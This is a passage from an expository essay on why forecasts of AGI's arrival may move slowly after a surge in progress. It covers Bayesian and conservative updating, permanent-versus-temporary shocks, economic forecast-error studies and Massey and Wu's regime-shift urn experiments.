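Suppose the one-month rate is 15% and will stay there under the new policy, but would drop to 9% under the old one. If traders see a 10% chance that the old policy will be back within a month, and a 20% chance within two, they expect the one-month rate to average 14.4% after one month and 13.8% after two. A fair three-month rate is the average of 15, 14.4 and 13.8, or 14.4%. As long as the new policy lasts, lending for three months at 14.4% always earns less than lending month by month at 15%, even though the traders have made no mistake.

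Returns on three-month deposits did fall relative to those on one-month deposits in this period, and the Federal Reserve did return to steadier rates in late 1982. Lewis estimated what probability of a switch would account for the returns, and found the estimates plausible. This makes the explanation credible, but the evidence covers only one policy and one reversal. She notes that the bias would disappear in a sample that included enough of both regimes. AGI forecasters don't have such a sample for the present surge.

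Lewis's traders know which policy is in force and doubt only that it will continue. Their errors all point the same way even if π never changes and they learn nothing. The AGI forecaster doesn't know whether she is already in a lasting regime, so she learns something each quarter and revises her date. If the regime is a lasting one, her dates are too late throughout, as in the peso problem, but they also move earlier as she learns.

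### A conservative who makes the same forecasts

A second forecaster also starts with a 30% probability on the lasting regime and has the same two dates in mind, but she thinks bursts are shorter, with a 36% chance of ending each quarter and a 64% chance of continuing. Another fast quarter therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.64, or about 1.56. By Bayes' rule, she should reach 72% after only four fast quarters.

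But she is conservative, with a c of 0.5 in the exponent rule that Edwards fitted to his students' answers. She therefore revises by the square root of the likelihood ratio of 1/0.64. This is 1/0.8, or 1.25, the same as the first forecaster's ratio. Her belief reaches 51% after four quarters and 72% after eight, and her mean date matches the first forecaster's in every quarter, so the two are observationally equivalent.

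They have many other twins. A forecaster with a c of 0.25 follows the same path if she thinks a burst has a 59% chance of ending each quarter, since 0.41 is about 0.8⁴. In general, if s is the probability that a burst survives a quarter, any pair of values that satisfies

(1/s)ᶜ = 1.25

gives the same forecasts. Edwards knew the correct ratio, but an observer of AGI forecasts has one equation with two unknowns.

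In this example, even the end of the surge doesn't distinguish the two forecasters. A lasting regime can't end, so when the surge ends, the likelihood ratio for the lasting regime is zero, and its square root is also zero. Both forecasts therefore jump to 2050 at the same time.

The same result holds when one slow quarter does not settle whether the surge will last. Suppose the Bayesian expects slow progress in 5% of quarters in a lasting regime and 20% of quarters in a burst. A fast quarter then multiplies her odds that the regime is lasting by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and a slow quarter multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. A conservative with a c of 0.5 who expects slow progress in 1.9% of quarters in a lasting regime and 30.4% in a burst makes the same revisions, whatever order the fast and slow quarters come in.

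The conservative is still making a mistake, which she could find by comparing her beliefs with each other. In the original example, she gives a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.36) that the surge ends next quarter, which would take her belief in the lasting regime to zero, and a 75% chance that it continues, which would raise that belief to 35%. Her expected belief next quarter is therefore 26%, not the 30% she holds today, which violates conservation of expected evidence. An observer can't see this from her published dates, and would have to ask her how long she thinks bursts last or find another way to break the equivalence.

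Which forecaster is more accurate depends on how long bursts really last. If 30% of surges last and bursts end with 20% probability each quarter, the conservative's forecasts are exactly right, because she overestimates the strength of the evidence but gives it too little weight, and the two errors cancel. If bursts really end with 36% probability each quarter, both forecasters revise too slowly, the first only because she is mistaken about how long bursts last.

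*Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks* (Qiu, 2026) studies a similar error among investors. The investors apply Bayes' rule to a model that underestimates how often the returns on some kinds of investment change permanently. As a result, they make persistent errors even though they give every observation the full weight their model implies.

### Permanent and temporary changes

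In the burst example, progress is either fast or slow, and its speed gives the forecaster no further information. Real measures of progress go up and down by varying amounts, and she has to decide how much of each change will last. Statisticians often treat such a series as the sum of a permanent and a temporary component:

measured rate = underlying rate + noise

next underlying rate = underlying rate + permanent shock

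The underlying rate follows a random walk, so each shock to it is permanent. Noise affects only one measurement. The forecaster sees only the measured rate, so when it rises she can't tell whether the underlying rate or the noise has changed.

Her best response is to close a fixed share of the gap between her forecast and the latest measurement. This share, called the gain, depends on q, the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the noise. The larger q is, the more of a typical surprise reflects real change rather than noise.

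The formula for the gain takes only a few steps to derive. Let the noise have a variance of 1, and let P be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the underlying rate just before a new measurement. The measurement can surprise her because the underlying rate isn't what she thought or because of noise, so the share of the surprise that she should believe is

gain = P / (P + 1)

After she has used the measurement, her remaining uncertainty is also P / (P + 1), the same number as the gain. The next permanent shock then adds q to it. Once her uncertainty has settled down, it must return to the same P before each measurement, so P = gain + q. Putting this into the first equation gives

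gain² + q × gain − q = 0

and the positive solution is

gain = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

In *Martingale unobserved component models*, Shephard (2013) gives an equivalent formula and credits the basic result to John Muth's 1960 work. Because the forecaster closes the same share of the gap each time, the weight she gives to each old measurement shrinks by a constant factor with every new one.

The gain is 0.62 when q is 1 and 0.27 when q is 0.1. Suppose AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year on some index, and the rate rises to 20 and stays there. A forecaster with a gain of 0.62 raises her estimate of the underlying rate from 10 to 16.2, 18.5 and 19.4 over the next three measurements. A second forecaster, with a gain of 0.27, raises hers to 12.7, 14.7 and 16.1. She moves more slowly because, in her experience, most changes in the rate fade. Shephard also measures how long old data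 keep counting, using the time it takes for a measurement's weight to fall to a tenth of the newest one's. This takes about two and a half periods when q is 1 and more than seven when q is 0.1.

Here too, a conservative forecaster can make the same forecasts as an unbiased one. A forecaster who believes that q is 1 should have a gain of 0.62. If she makes only 44% of each revision that her beliefs call for, her gain is 0.27, the same as that of an unbiased forecaster who believes that q is 0.1. Their forecasts match for any series of measurements, whether or not the surge lasts.

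If the unbiased forecaster is right about q, her successive revisions are uncorrelated in the long run, so she would pass Nordhaus's test. But after the rate doubles permanently, her revisions are 2.7, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1 points, all upward. In other periods the rate jumps for a single year, and she revises upward once and then downward several times. The two kinds of episode offset each other over the whole series, but an analyst who selects only the surges that lasted will find a drift every time.

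The model fits AI progress imperfectly because its noise lasts for only one measurement, while a burst of progress can last several years. Shephard describes a version in which the temporary component fades gradually. A second fast year is then weaker evidence of a permanent change, because the burst that produced the first may still be under way. He also lets q vary over time. A forecaster who comes to think permanent changes have become more common should raise her gain and revise faster.

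The gain is also the same for small and large surprises, because the model assumes that both kinds of shock follow a bell curve. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) describes what happens when they don't. If the components of a total have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, an unusually large total usually comes almost entirely from one component. For example, a year with very many earthquake deaths probably had one enormous earthquake. When the tails are light, a total that large tends to mean that several components were high together.

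Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and one year in twenty brings a permanent jump of 10 points. A forecaster should nearly ignore a measurement 2 points above her forecast, because it is almost certainly noise. If the measurement is 10 points above, she should revise at once, because noise alone would hardly ever produce that and the jump is almost certainly real. If instead the measurements are prone to huge flukes and real changes are always modest, she should move her forecast by a smaller fraction of a very large surprise than of a moderate one. Doubt about persistence therefore justifies gradual revision only when a temporary burst could plausibly be as large as the surge.

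### Brav and Heaton's two estimators

In *Competing Theories of Financial Anomalies* (2002), Alon Brav and J. B. Heaton compared the two explanations as accounts of stock price patterns that seem to show investors reacting badly to news. Textbook rational investors know how the economy generates the data they see, and they also process it correctly. Behavioural theories drop the assumption that investors process the data correctly, while theories of "rational structural uncertainty" keep it but drop the assumption that investors know what generates the data.

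They wrote down an estimator of each kind. The conservative estimator gives too much weight to the investor's prior beliefs and too little to new data. The Bayesian estimator allows that the average of the series may have changed at some unknown point. It computes an estimate for each possible change point and weights that estimate by how well the change point fits the data. When the average does change, both estimators approach the new average gradually, so it is hard to tell from the estimates alone whether the investor is irrational or uncertain.

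A simpler version of the problem shows why the Bayesian takes so long. Suppose progress has been 10 points a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that the rate changes permanently to 20. Measurements of the rate have a standard deviation of 10 points. For simplicity, suppose also that every measurement happens to equal the true rate.

During the first 20 years the forecaster measures 10 each time, and her probability that the rate has changed stays at about 3% rather than falling to zero, because a change could always have happened recently. After year 20 the rate doubles to 20. A measurement of 20 favours a change by a likelihood ratio of only 1.65, because noise of this size often produces a 20 when the true rate is 10. Her probability of a change rises over the next five years to 8%, 15%, 25%, 38% and 51%, and it reaches 84% after eight. Her estimate of the rate climbs from 10.3 to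 15.1 in five years and 18.4 in eight, whereas someone who knew about the break would have estimated 20 immediately.

Brav and Heaton also remark that the conservative formula is itself a Bayesian formula with a different prior. This is easiest to see when a forecaster is averaging measurements of a rate that doesn't change. If her earlier evidence is worth k measurements and she then collects n new ones, the correct estimate is

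(k × old estimate + n × average of new measurements) / (k + n)

Suppose her earlier evidence is worth four measurements. After four new ones, she should move her estimate halfway to their average. If she is conservative and treats her earlier evidence as worth twelve measurements, she moves only a quarter of the way, as would a Bayesian whose earlier evidence really was worth twelve. If the measurements follow a bell curve, Edwards's exponent rule with a c of one third gives the same estimate, because counting each new measurement as a third of one has the same effect on the estimate as tripling the weight of the old evidence.

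An observer can't determine from the formula whether the forecaster is biased. He would need to know what evidence she had before the surge began and how much confidence it justified. An AGI forecaster may be right to revise slowly if she has studied many technological booms that fizzled, but not if she has merely grown attached to her old date, even if the forecasts are the same.

### Overreaction when nothing has changed

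A forecaster who is unsure whether a change will persist revises slowly after a real break, but she also reacts to breaks that haven't happened. In the smaller version of Brav and Heaton's problem, suppose the rate stays at 10 after year 20 and noise produces three measurements of 20 in a row. Her probability of a change rises to 25%, as it would after a real break, and her estimate of the rate rises to 12.5. Someone who knew that the rate was fixed at 10 would have kept her estimate at 10.

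A forecaster who is sure that the underlying rate never changes, but doesn't know what it is, should average all her measurements, so the twenty-first gets a weight of 1/21, or less than 5%. A forecaster who allows for permanent changes, and puts q at 0.1, gives the same measurement a weight, or gain, of 27%. She is overreacting to noise by a factor of more than five if the rate has been constant, but if it has just jumped, she is closing only 27% of a gap that she would close entirely if she knew.

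The forecaster with 2035 and 2050 in mind faces this risk too. If the surge is a burst that happens to last eight quarters, her mean date moves earlier by more than six years, then later by nearly eleven when the burst ends. Critics would probably accuse her of getting carried away, although the same revisions toward an earlier date would have looked too timid if the surge had continued.

She can't avoid both criticisms by revising at a different speed. With a gain of 0.62 instead of 0.27, she would reach the right answer sooner after a lasting change, but she would also treat 62% of every fluke as lasting. The best gain depends on how often changes in the rate of progress are permanent.

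## Evidence from economic forecasts that learning alone can look like underreaction

A forecaster rarely knows in advance how often changes last, so she has to learn this too. Economists can study this problem with better data than AGI offers, because they have decades of forecasts of interest rates, exchange rates and growth, and know how each one turned out.

Economists usually call forecasters rational if nothing they knew at the time would have predicted their errors. Like the textbook investors that Brav and Heaton describe, such forecasters must know the process that generates the data and use their information efficiently. Someone who uses her information perfectly but doesn't know the process may make errors that follow a pattern she couldn't have foreseen from what she knew. According to *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021), economists have recognized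 since at least Friedman's *Optimal expectations and the extreme information assumptions of 'rational expectations' macromodels* (1979) that learning about the process can change how even a perfectly rational person's forecasts behave.

Friedman's (1980) *Survey Evidence on the 'Rationality' of Interest Rate Expectations* examined eight years of survey predictions of six interest rates. The predictions were biased, and respondents failed to make full use of the information in past rate movements, especially when predicting six months ahead. Either they used their information badly, or they didn't know how interest rates behaved.

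### A regression of errors on revisions

Many economists now test for underreaction with a regression that Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed in 2015:

forecast error = α + β × revision + noise

The forecast error is the outcome minus the latest forecast, and the revision is the latest forecast minus the previous forecast of the same outcome. If a forecaster knows the process and uses her information efficiently, β is zero, because she knew her revision when she made the latest forecast and already took it into account. If β is positive, outcomes tend to be above her forecast after she raises it and below it after she lowers it. Her revisions tend to be in the right direction but too small, so economists interpret a positive β as underreaction and a negative one as overreaction.

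Suppose a forecaster moves only a share m of the way from her old forecast to the best available one. If the gap between them is 10 points and m is 0.8, she revises by 8 points and on average falls 2 points short, so β is 2/8, or 0.25. In general,

β = (1 − m) / m

A β of 1 means that she goes only halfway.

Nordhaus's test compares one revision with the next, whereas this regression compares a revision with the full gap remaining between the revised forecast and the outcome. It can therefore detect a forecaster who revises too little and doesn't correct this before the outcome is known. But it requires the outcome, so nobody can run it on forecasts of AGI's arrival date until AGI exists.

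The formula also assumes that she could have made the best forecast. If only someone who knew the true process could have made it, β can be positive even though she revised all the way to the best forecast her evidence supported.

### The rising dollar

In the early 1980s the dollar was repeatedly stronger than the market expected. Traders' forecasts in surveys were too low, and so were forward rates, the prices at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later. Some economists concluded that the market was irrational. Lewis (1989) proposed in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* that traders were learning about a change in the demand for money.

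From the autumn of 1981, Americans held more money than expected from their past behaviour. The velocity of money, the rate at which it changes hands, had grown by about 3.4% a year since 1947 but began to fall. The Federal Reserve's operating procedure at the time kept it from supplying all the extra money people wanted, so the higher demand pushed the dollar up. The higher demand surprised both the Federal Reserve and traders.

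Lewis's traders consider two processes for the growth of money demand, an old one and a new one with higher average growth. Both have random noise from month to month. The traders use Bayes' rule to update their probability that the new process has begun, and they forecast with a weighted average of the two. If the new process has begun, then while they are learning they attribute too much of each month's high demand to noise and expect too little future growth. Both errors make their forecasts of the dollar too low on average.

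Lewis couldn't observe what traders believed, so she assumed that by mid-1984 they were 99.9% sure of the new process, then applied Bayes' rule backwards through the monthly data to find what they should have believed earlier. The implied probability of the new process stays below 10% throughout 1982 and jumps to 55% in February 1983. It is down to 11% in April, then reaches 97% in August. Learning from noisy data can thus involve large steps and reversals, whereas a forecaster who learns each quarter only that a surge hasn't ended revises smoothly.

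Forward rates underpredicted the dollar by an average of 0.95% a month against the German mark and 1.08% against the British pound. In Lewis's model, learning produces an average error of 0.42% to 0.50% if expectations of the future have only a weak effect on today's exchange rate, and 0.71% to 0.77% if they have a stronger one. She emphasized the lower figures, which rest on more cautious assumptions and account for about half of the error. If the effect were stronger still, learning could account for all of the error against the mark.

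The model does much worse at matching individual months. Lewis's variances and covariances imply a correlation below 0.1 between the model's forecast errors and the actual ones in every version she reports. She warned that such comparisons are biased towards zero because the errors from learning disappear by the end of the period. Even so, her evidence is one average from one episode, and she chose the change in money demand knowing that the dollar had risen.

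### Forty years of Treasury-bill forecasts

Farmer and colleagues used a much longer record. Every quarter, the Philadelphia Fed asks professional forecasters to predict the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which are short loans to the US government. From 1981 to 2019, the average forecast had a β of 0.23 one quarter ahead, 0.34 two quarters ahead and 0.62 three quarters ahead. If the forecasters were simply moving part of the way to the best forecast, they were moving 81%, 75% and 62% of the way. The estimates of β are imprecise, and only the one for three quarters ahead is clearly different from zero.

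The forecasters also erred repeatedly in the same direction. They kept expecting rates to turn back up when rates were falling, as in 1985–87 and 2001–03, and they expected too slow a rise when rates were rising. On average, their year-ahead forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high.

To see whether learning could produce this record, Farmer and colleagues built artificial forecasters who follow Bayes' rule. These forecasters treat the interest rate as the sum of a permanent and a temporary component, as in the model Shephard describes. They don't know what share of the shocks is permanent or how quickly the temporary component fades, so they have to learn both from the data. They start in 1951, when the Federal Reserve regained the independence it had given up to hold rates down during the war.

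Farmer and colleagues then searched for the beliefs that forecasters would have needed in 1951 to best reproduce the anomalies in the real forecasts and in bond yields. In the best match, the simulated forecasters think that about 76% of the temporary component survives each quarter, so half of a temporary shock is gone within eight months. They think permanent changes account for only about 9% of the variance of shocks. Given the actual history of interest rates, these forecasters have a β of 0.39, 0.56 and 0.89 at the three horizons, so they appear to underreact even more than the real ones.

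Interest rates rose for decades until the early 1980s and then fell for decades. The artificial forecasters underestimated how long each trend would last. By 2019 they estimated that about 90% of the temporary component survives each quarter, up from 76%.

### Simulations in which the truth is known

Nobody knows the true process behind actual interest rates, so the historical record can't show whether the artificial forecasters' beliefs were wrong. Farmer and colleagues therefore simulated interest rates from processes they had chosen. For each of three cases they generated 500 samples of 275 quarters, the length of the period from 1951 to 2019. The forecasters use the right model and follow Bayes' rule exactly, but they start by expecting too much persistence in one case, too little in another, and about the right amount in the third. Those who expect too much have the same starting beliefs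 as those whose beliefs are centred on the truth, but they face interest rates whose changes fade much faster.

| Starting belief | β, one quarter ahead | β, two quarters ahead | β, three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects too little persistence | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Centred on the truth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expects too much persistence | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.53 |
| Real forecasters, 1981–2019 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

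When the rate rises by a point, a forecaster who expects too little persistence assumes that most of the rise will soon fade. She raises her forecast for later quarters, but by too little, so the outcome is usually higher still. A forecaster who expects too much persistence raises her forecast too far. The real figures are typical of the samples in which forecasters expected too little persistence. When beliefs were centred on the truth, β was smaller than the real one in at least 99% of the samples.

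A rational forecaster whose revisions keep falling short has already learned from those errors, since they come from the same data she uses to update her beliefs about persistence. They give her no further reason to make larger revisions. At every date, her own probabilities imply that her next error will average zero, as conservation of expected evidence requires. An economist who runs the regression decades later can find a pattern in her errors only by using data she didn't have.

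Trying to correct for the pattern can make forecasts less accurate. Farmer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Francesco Bianchi, Sydney Ludvigson and Sai Ma, in which past revisions predicted errors in hindsight, but adding them to a forecasting model made its forecasts of new data worse.

### Why seventy years is not enough

The simulated forecasters who initially expect too little persistence still underestimate it by a wide margin after almost 70 years. They have 275 observations, but quarterly movements contain little information about the long run.

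Suppose a shock raises the interest rate by one point. If 95% of it survives each quarter, 0.95 points remain after one quarter, whereas a permanent shock would leave the full point. The difference is only 0.05 points, and a new shock has arrived by then. After five years the fading shock is down to 0.36 points, so the difference has grown to 0.64. But there have also been twenty new shocks. If these are permanent and about a point each, up or down, their sum will typically be around 4.5 points, which makes the 0.64-point difference hard to detect.

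When a rise in rates lasts longer than expected, the forecasters also have two ways to explain it: temporary shocks may fade more slowly than they thought, or a larger share of shocks may be permanent. The two explanations fit the short-run data about equally well but lead to different forecasts for the distant future. Economists call this problem confounded learning. When Farmer and colleagues removed the permanent component, forecasters learned much sooner how quickly the temporary one fades, though it still took them several decades.

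The forecasters in this simulation also start far from the truth. The true share of the temporary component that survives each quarter is 95%, but their initial belief about it is a bell curve centred on 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The truth is five and a half standard deviations away, so they have almost ruled it out. Forecasters who were less certain at the start would learn faster, and the 70-year figure is best read as showing how slow learning can be after a bad start.

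Forecasters also learn quickly when changes fade fast or a pattern repeats often, as the seasons do. Slow learning can't explain underreaction to a cycle that a forecaster has seen many times. AGI forecasters have thousands of benchmark results, but they have seen few surges in AI progress from beginning to end, and they would need to see more to learn how long surges last.

### Choosing beliefs to fit the errors

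An obvious objection to Farmer and colleagues' account is that they chose the forecasters' starting beliefs because those beliefs reproduced the errors. With enough freedom to choose starting beliefs, one could excuse almost any forecasting record. Their method can also reproduce overreaction. The Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of US economic growth overreact at long horizons, with a β of −1.63 four years ahead and −1.46 five years ahead. Artificial forecasters with suitable starting beliefs about growth have a β of −0.78 and −1.22 at the same horizons. Because the account can produce both underreaction and overreaction, it needs independent evidence of what people believed at the start.

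Farmer and colleagues found such evidence in the history of interest rates. By 1951, Britain and the United States had spent most of the previous two centuries on gold or silver standards, and changes in interest rates had usually been short-lived. The yield on British government bonds never rose above 6% between 1727 and 1951, even during the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. A forecaster in 1951 would reasonably have expected a rise in rates to fade, and had no reason to expect the enormous rise and fall that followed.

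The model also had only four adjustable numbers, the centre and spread of two beliefs, with which to match four kinds of forecast error and two puzzles about bond yields at several horizons. When the forecasters in the model were allowed to reset one of their beliefs in 1990, it matched a further fact that had not been used in the fitting. A single combination of interest rates predicts more than 40% of the variation in one-year excess returns on two- to five-year bonds in the real market, and 46% to 50% in the model.

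A third reply is that β is positive even without the fitted beliefs. Forecasters who start with nearly flat beliefs, which favour no particular degree of persistence, have a β of 0.36, 0.51 and 0.80 over the real history. Their forecasts are no more accurate on average than forecasts made with the fitted beliefs, so it would be hard to call the fitted beliefs a mistake that hurts accuracy. However, flat beliefs reproduce the behaviour of bond yields much less well.

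But this third reply creates another difficulty. Farmer and colleagues also gave their forecasters, from the start, approximately the beliefs that the others had reached by 2019. These forecasters still have a β of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.74. If wrong starting beliefs alone caused the underreaction, starting with the lessons of 70 years should have brought these figures much closer to zero. Perhaps 70 years was too short to learn the truth, or the long fall in rates would have seemed unlikely even to someone with accurate beliefs. Interest rates may also have momentum that the model leaves out, since central banks often change them in several steps in the same direction. The simulations show that poor starting beliefs can produce underreaction, but the historical exercise doesn't establish how much of the real forecasters' underreaction came from such beliefs.

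### Regime shifts without any learning

Forecast errors can be predictable in hindsight even when forecasters have nothing to learn about the process. In *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, Hajdini and Kurmann (2024) study forecasters who know the process, the current regime and the probability of a switch. As in the peso problem, they are uncertain only about which regime will come next.

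In their simplest model, a shock has a large effect on the economy in one regime and a small effect in the other. Suppose the effect is 2 in the strong regime and 0.5 in the weak one, each regime has a 70% chance of continuing, and 90% of a shock survives to the next quarter. After a shock of 1 in the strong regime, the correct forecast for the next quarter is

0.9 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 1.395

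If the strong regime continues, the average outcome is 1.8, which is 0.405 above the forecast. If the weak regime takes over, the average outcome is 0.45, which is 0.945 below it. These errors cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, 70% and 30%. But the forecaster appears to underreact in a period when the strong regime happens to continue more often than usual, and to overreact when it ends more often than usual. The pattern disappears in a long enough sample, but Hajdini and Kurmann's simulations suggest that the 100 to 200 quarters of survey data economists typically have are too few for that.

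Real forecasts do vary in this way. For US inflation a year ahead, β is 1.01 from 1970 to 2019, but only 0.11 from 1983 to 2019. For output growth, it falls from 0.72 to 0.51. When Hajdini and Kurmann estimated the regression over successive ten-year windows, the coefficients rose and fell in large waves. They argue that this challenges theories in which people always underreact or always overreact.

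The fall in the inflation coefficient also fits a learning account. Inflation in the 1970s lasted longer than earlier experience suggested, and by 1983 forecasters had had time to learn from it. But conservatism could also explain the fall, because it can vary. Edwards's students were more conservative when the evidence was stronger, and the inflation of the 1970s was probably stronger evidence than the small movements of later decades. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 0.46 for the whole period and 0.22 for the later one.

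Hajdini and Kurmann then tested whether regime shifts could explain the actual coefficients. They estimated a standard model of the US economy in which monetary policy switches between reacting strongly and weakly to inflation. They used it to simulate the forecasts of fully informed, rational people, and counted how often the simulated coefficients were as far from their average as the real ones.

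They report that the test "fails to decisively reject" rationality, but the results vary by regression and period. In regressions of errors on the current level of inflation or growth, the actual coefficients are well within the simulated range. Most of the ten-year windows also fall inside the range that covers 90% of simulations, although estimates from only 40 quarters are so noisy that this is an easy test to pass. In the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression over the whole period, the test rejects rationality. The simulated values of β average about −0.02 for both inflation and growth, and values as extreme as the actual estimates of 1.01 and 0.72 came up in about one simulation in a thousand or fewer. For the period after 1983, the test still rejects rationality for growth but not for inflation.

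So this kind of regime shift doesn't explain the underreaction in the full record. Hajdini and Kurmann suggest that other kinds might, such as changes in the long-run trend of inflation or growth. Their test also isn't evidence against the kind of learning Farmer and colleagues describe, because its simulated forecasters know the process from the start.

### Why an average moves more slowly than its members

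Most of these coefficients come from the average of many people's forecasts, and an average can underreact when none of its members does.

Suppose everyone expects an interest rate of 4%, and each forecaster then receives a private estimate of where it is heading. The errors in these estimates are independent and typically as large as the forecasters' initial uncertainty. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster should move halfway from 4% to her own estimate. If the rate is heading for 6%, some will receive an estimate of 5% and forecast 4.5%, while others will receive 7% and forecast 5.5%. The errors cancel out across a large group, so the average estimate is 6% but the average forecast is only 5%. The average forecast has risen by one point and is still one point too low, which gives a β of 1.

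Each member has a β of zero over many such occasions. She revises upwards too much when her estimate is too high and too little when it is too low, but revising halfway towards her estimate is the best she can do on average. Nobody has seen the group's average estimate, which deserves more trust than any single estimate.

A group's average forecast also looks like underreaction when some members haven't yet noticed the news. If 80% of them move all the way to the best forecast and 20% don't move, the average moves 80% of the way and has a β of 0.25, the same as one person who always stops 20% short. An observer who sees only the average can't tell whether some people haven't noticed the news or each person revises too little.

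This matters because individual forecasters often seem to overreact. Farmer and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Pedro Bordalo and others, who found that average forecasts of economic variables usually underreact, while individual forecasts of several of those variables overreact. Hajdini and Kurmann caution that whether individuals overreact or underreact depends on the period and on how one treats extreme forecasts. For exchange rates, *The Role of Beliefs in Asset Prices* also concludes from surveys that differences in what forecasters know play a key role in underreaction.

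Interest rates were an exception in Bordalo's study because individuals underreacted too, though much less than the average forecast did. When Farmer and colleagues pooled the individual Treasury-bill forecasts, β was 0.05, 0.18 and 0.29 at the three horizons, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.62 for the average forecast. At the two longer horizons, about half of the apparent underreaction disappears in the individual forecasts. This is also awkward for their model, because it describes how a single person learns, and with the fitted beliefs it gives β of 0.39, 0.56 and 0.89, at least three times the individual values.

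Farmer and colleagues doubt that differences in information explain much in this case, because professional forecasters follow the news every day and can all see the Treasury-bill rate exactly. They cite Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann, who found that forecasters disagree most about the distant future and keep disagreeing over time. If forecasters differed only in the news they had, they would come to agree as it spread, so Patton and Timmermann attribute the disagreement to different starting beliefs.

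AGI forecasters also see mostly the same public evidence, but some work inside AI companies and see results long before others do. As that information spreads, a survey median or a platform's combined forecast could keep moving in the same direction even if every contributor revised correctly. Such movement is therefore poor evidence that individual forecasters are conservative.

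## How people detect change when the odds of change are known

The errors in economic forecasts could come from wrong beliefs about how long changes last or from poor use of the data, and we can rarely tell which from a forecasting record. In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell people exactly how likely a change is and how reliable the signals are. If people still revise their estimates incorrectly, the reason isn't that they didn't know these numbers.

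In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) ran three experiments in which people knew the odds of change. They wanted to know whether people can correctly apply Bayes' rule to a series that may have changed, as the uncertain investor does in Brav and Heaton's model.

### An urn that may switch

A computer draws balls from an urn that holds mostly red ones. Before each draw, it has a fixed chance, q, of switching permanently to an urn that holds mostly blue ones. The subject sees the balls but not the urns, and after each ball she gives the probability that the switch has happened. The urns mirror each other, so if the red urn is 60% red, the blue urn is 60% blue, and a blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of a switch.

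Edwards's students only had to multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio. This subject must first allow for the chance that the computer switched just before the draw. If her probability of a switch was p, it rises to p + q(1 − p), while the probability of no switch falls to (1 − p)(1 − q). Dividing one by the other and then applying the likelihood ratio gives

new odds = (old odds + q) / (1 − q) × likelihood ratio

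In an example from Massey and Wu (2003), *Understanding under- and over-reaction*, the first three balls are red, blue and blue. If the urns are 60-40 and the chance of a switch is 2% before each draw, the probability that a switch has happened is 10%. If the urns are 90-10 and the chance is 20%, the probability is 97%. Someone who reacts only to the colours and says 50% both times is 40 points too high in the first case and 47 points too low in the second.

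Their hypothesis, which they call system neglect, is that people attend mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them, described by the chance of a switch and the reliability of each ball. Such people should overreact when switches are rare and signals are noisy, because Bayes' rule then calls for little movement. They should underreact when switches are common and signals are precise. The hypothesis predicts only this contrast, not whether people react too much or too little overall.

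The idea comes from the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1992 that people notice how striking evidence is and neglect how much of it there is. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Four heads in five tosses look more convincing than 32 in 60. But the 60 tosses are stronger evidence that the coin favors heads, because heads outnumber tails by four rather than three, which makes the likelihood ratio about 30 rather than 13. Griffin and Tversky used this to explain why psychologists had found conservatism mostly with large samples and the opposite error mostly with small ones.

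### What the three experiments found

In Massey and Wu's first experiment, 40 students at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. The urns were 60-40, 75-25 or 90-10, and the chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The urn proportions and the chance of a switch stayed on the screen, and after each sequence the students found out whether and when the computer had switched. They earned $11.62 on average, whereas a perfect Bayesian would have earned $14.23.

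With 90-10 urns and a 20% chance of a switch, a blue ball should typically have raised a student's probability by 23 points, but it raised it by only 12. With 60-40 urns and a 2% chance of a switch, the probability should have risen by 5.6 points but rose by 2.2. The shortfall in points is larger in the unstable, precise setting, as the hypothesis predicts. But students made 50% of the correct revision in that setting and only 39% in the stable, noisy one, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

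These figures are medians, and by the median the students underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. By the average, which a few very large revisions can pull up, they overreacted in six settings and underreacted in six. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether people generally react too much or too little.

Massey and Wu found better evidence for system neglect by fitting a model to whole sequences of answers. The model multiplies the chance of a switch by α and raises the likelihood ratio to a power β, which works like Edwards's exponent c. Both are 1 for a Bayesian. A conservative would have a β below 1 in every setting, but the students' β fell from 1.78 with 60-40 urns to 0.78 with 90-10 urns. Their α fell from 1.69 when the chance of a switch was 2% to 0.50 when it was 20%. Both patterns show that the students treated different systems as more alike than they were.

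Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. When the correct answer is close to 100%, nearly all mistakes are too low, so random error looks like underreaction. To avoid this, Massey and Wu's second experiment used sequences for which the correct final answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, with 60-40 urns and a 5% chance of switching before each draw, three reds followed by three blues imply a 41% chance of a switch. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red also implies 41% with 80-20 urns and a 15% chance of switching before each draw. The 32 students still gave answers that were too high when the balls suggested a switch but the system made one unlikely, and too low in the opposite case. For 29 of them, most comparisons between settings fit system neglect.

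In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have predicted blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. When they first did so, the probability of a switch averaged only 11% in the noisiest and most stable setting, but 90% in the most precise and least stable one. Some of the delay in the latter setting is unavoidable, because a single blue ball there raises even a perfect Bayesian's probability of a switch from below 25% to about 70% or more.

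Overall, these students changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who report probabilities can adjust their previous answer slightly, while people who must choose a colour can only keep their answer or switch. If so, AGI forecasters, who report dates and probabilities, are more prone to underreact than people who must choose one option.

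### Rarer changes

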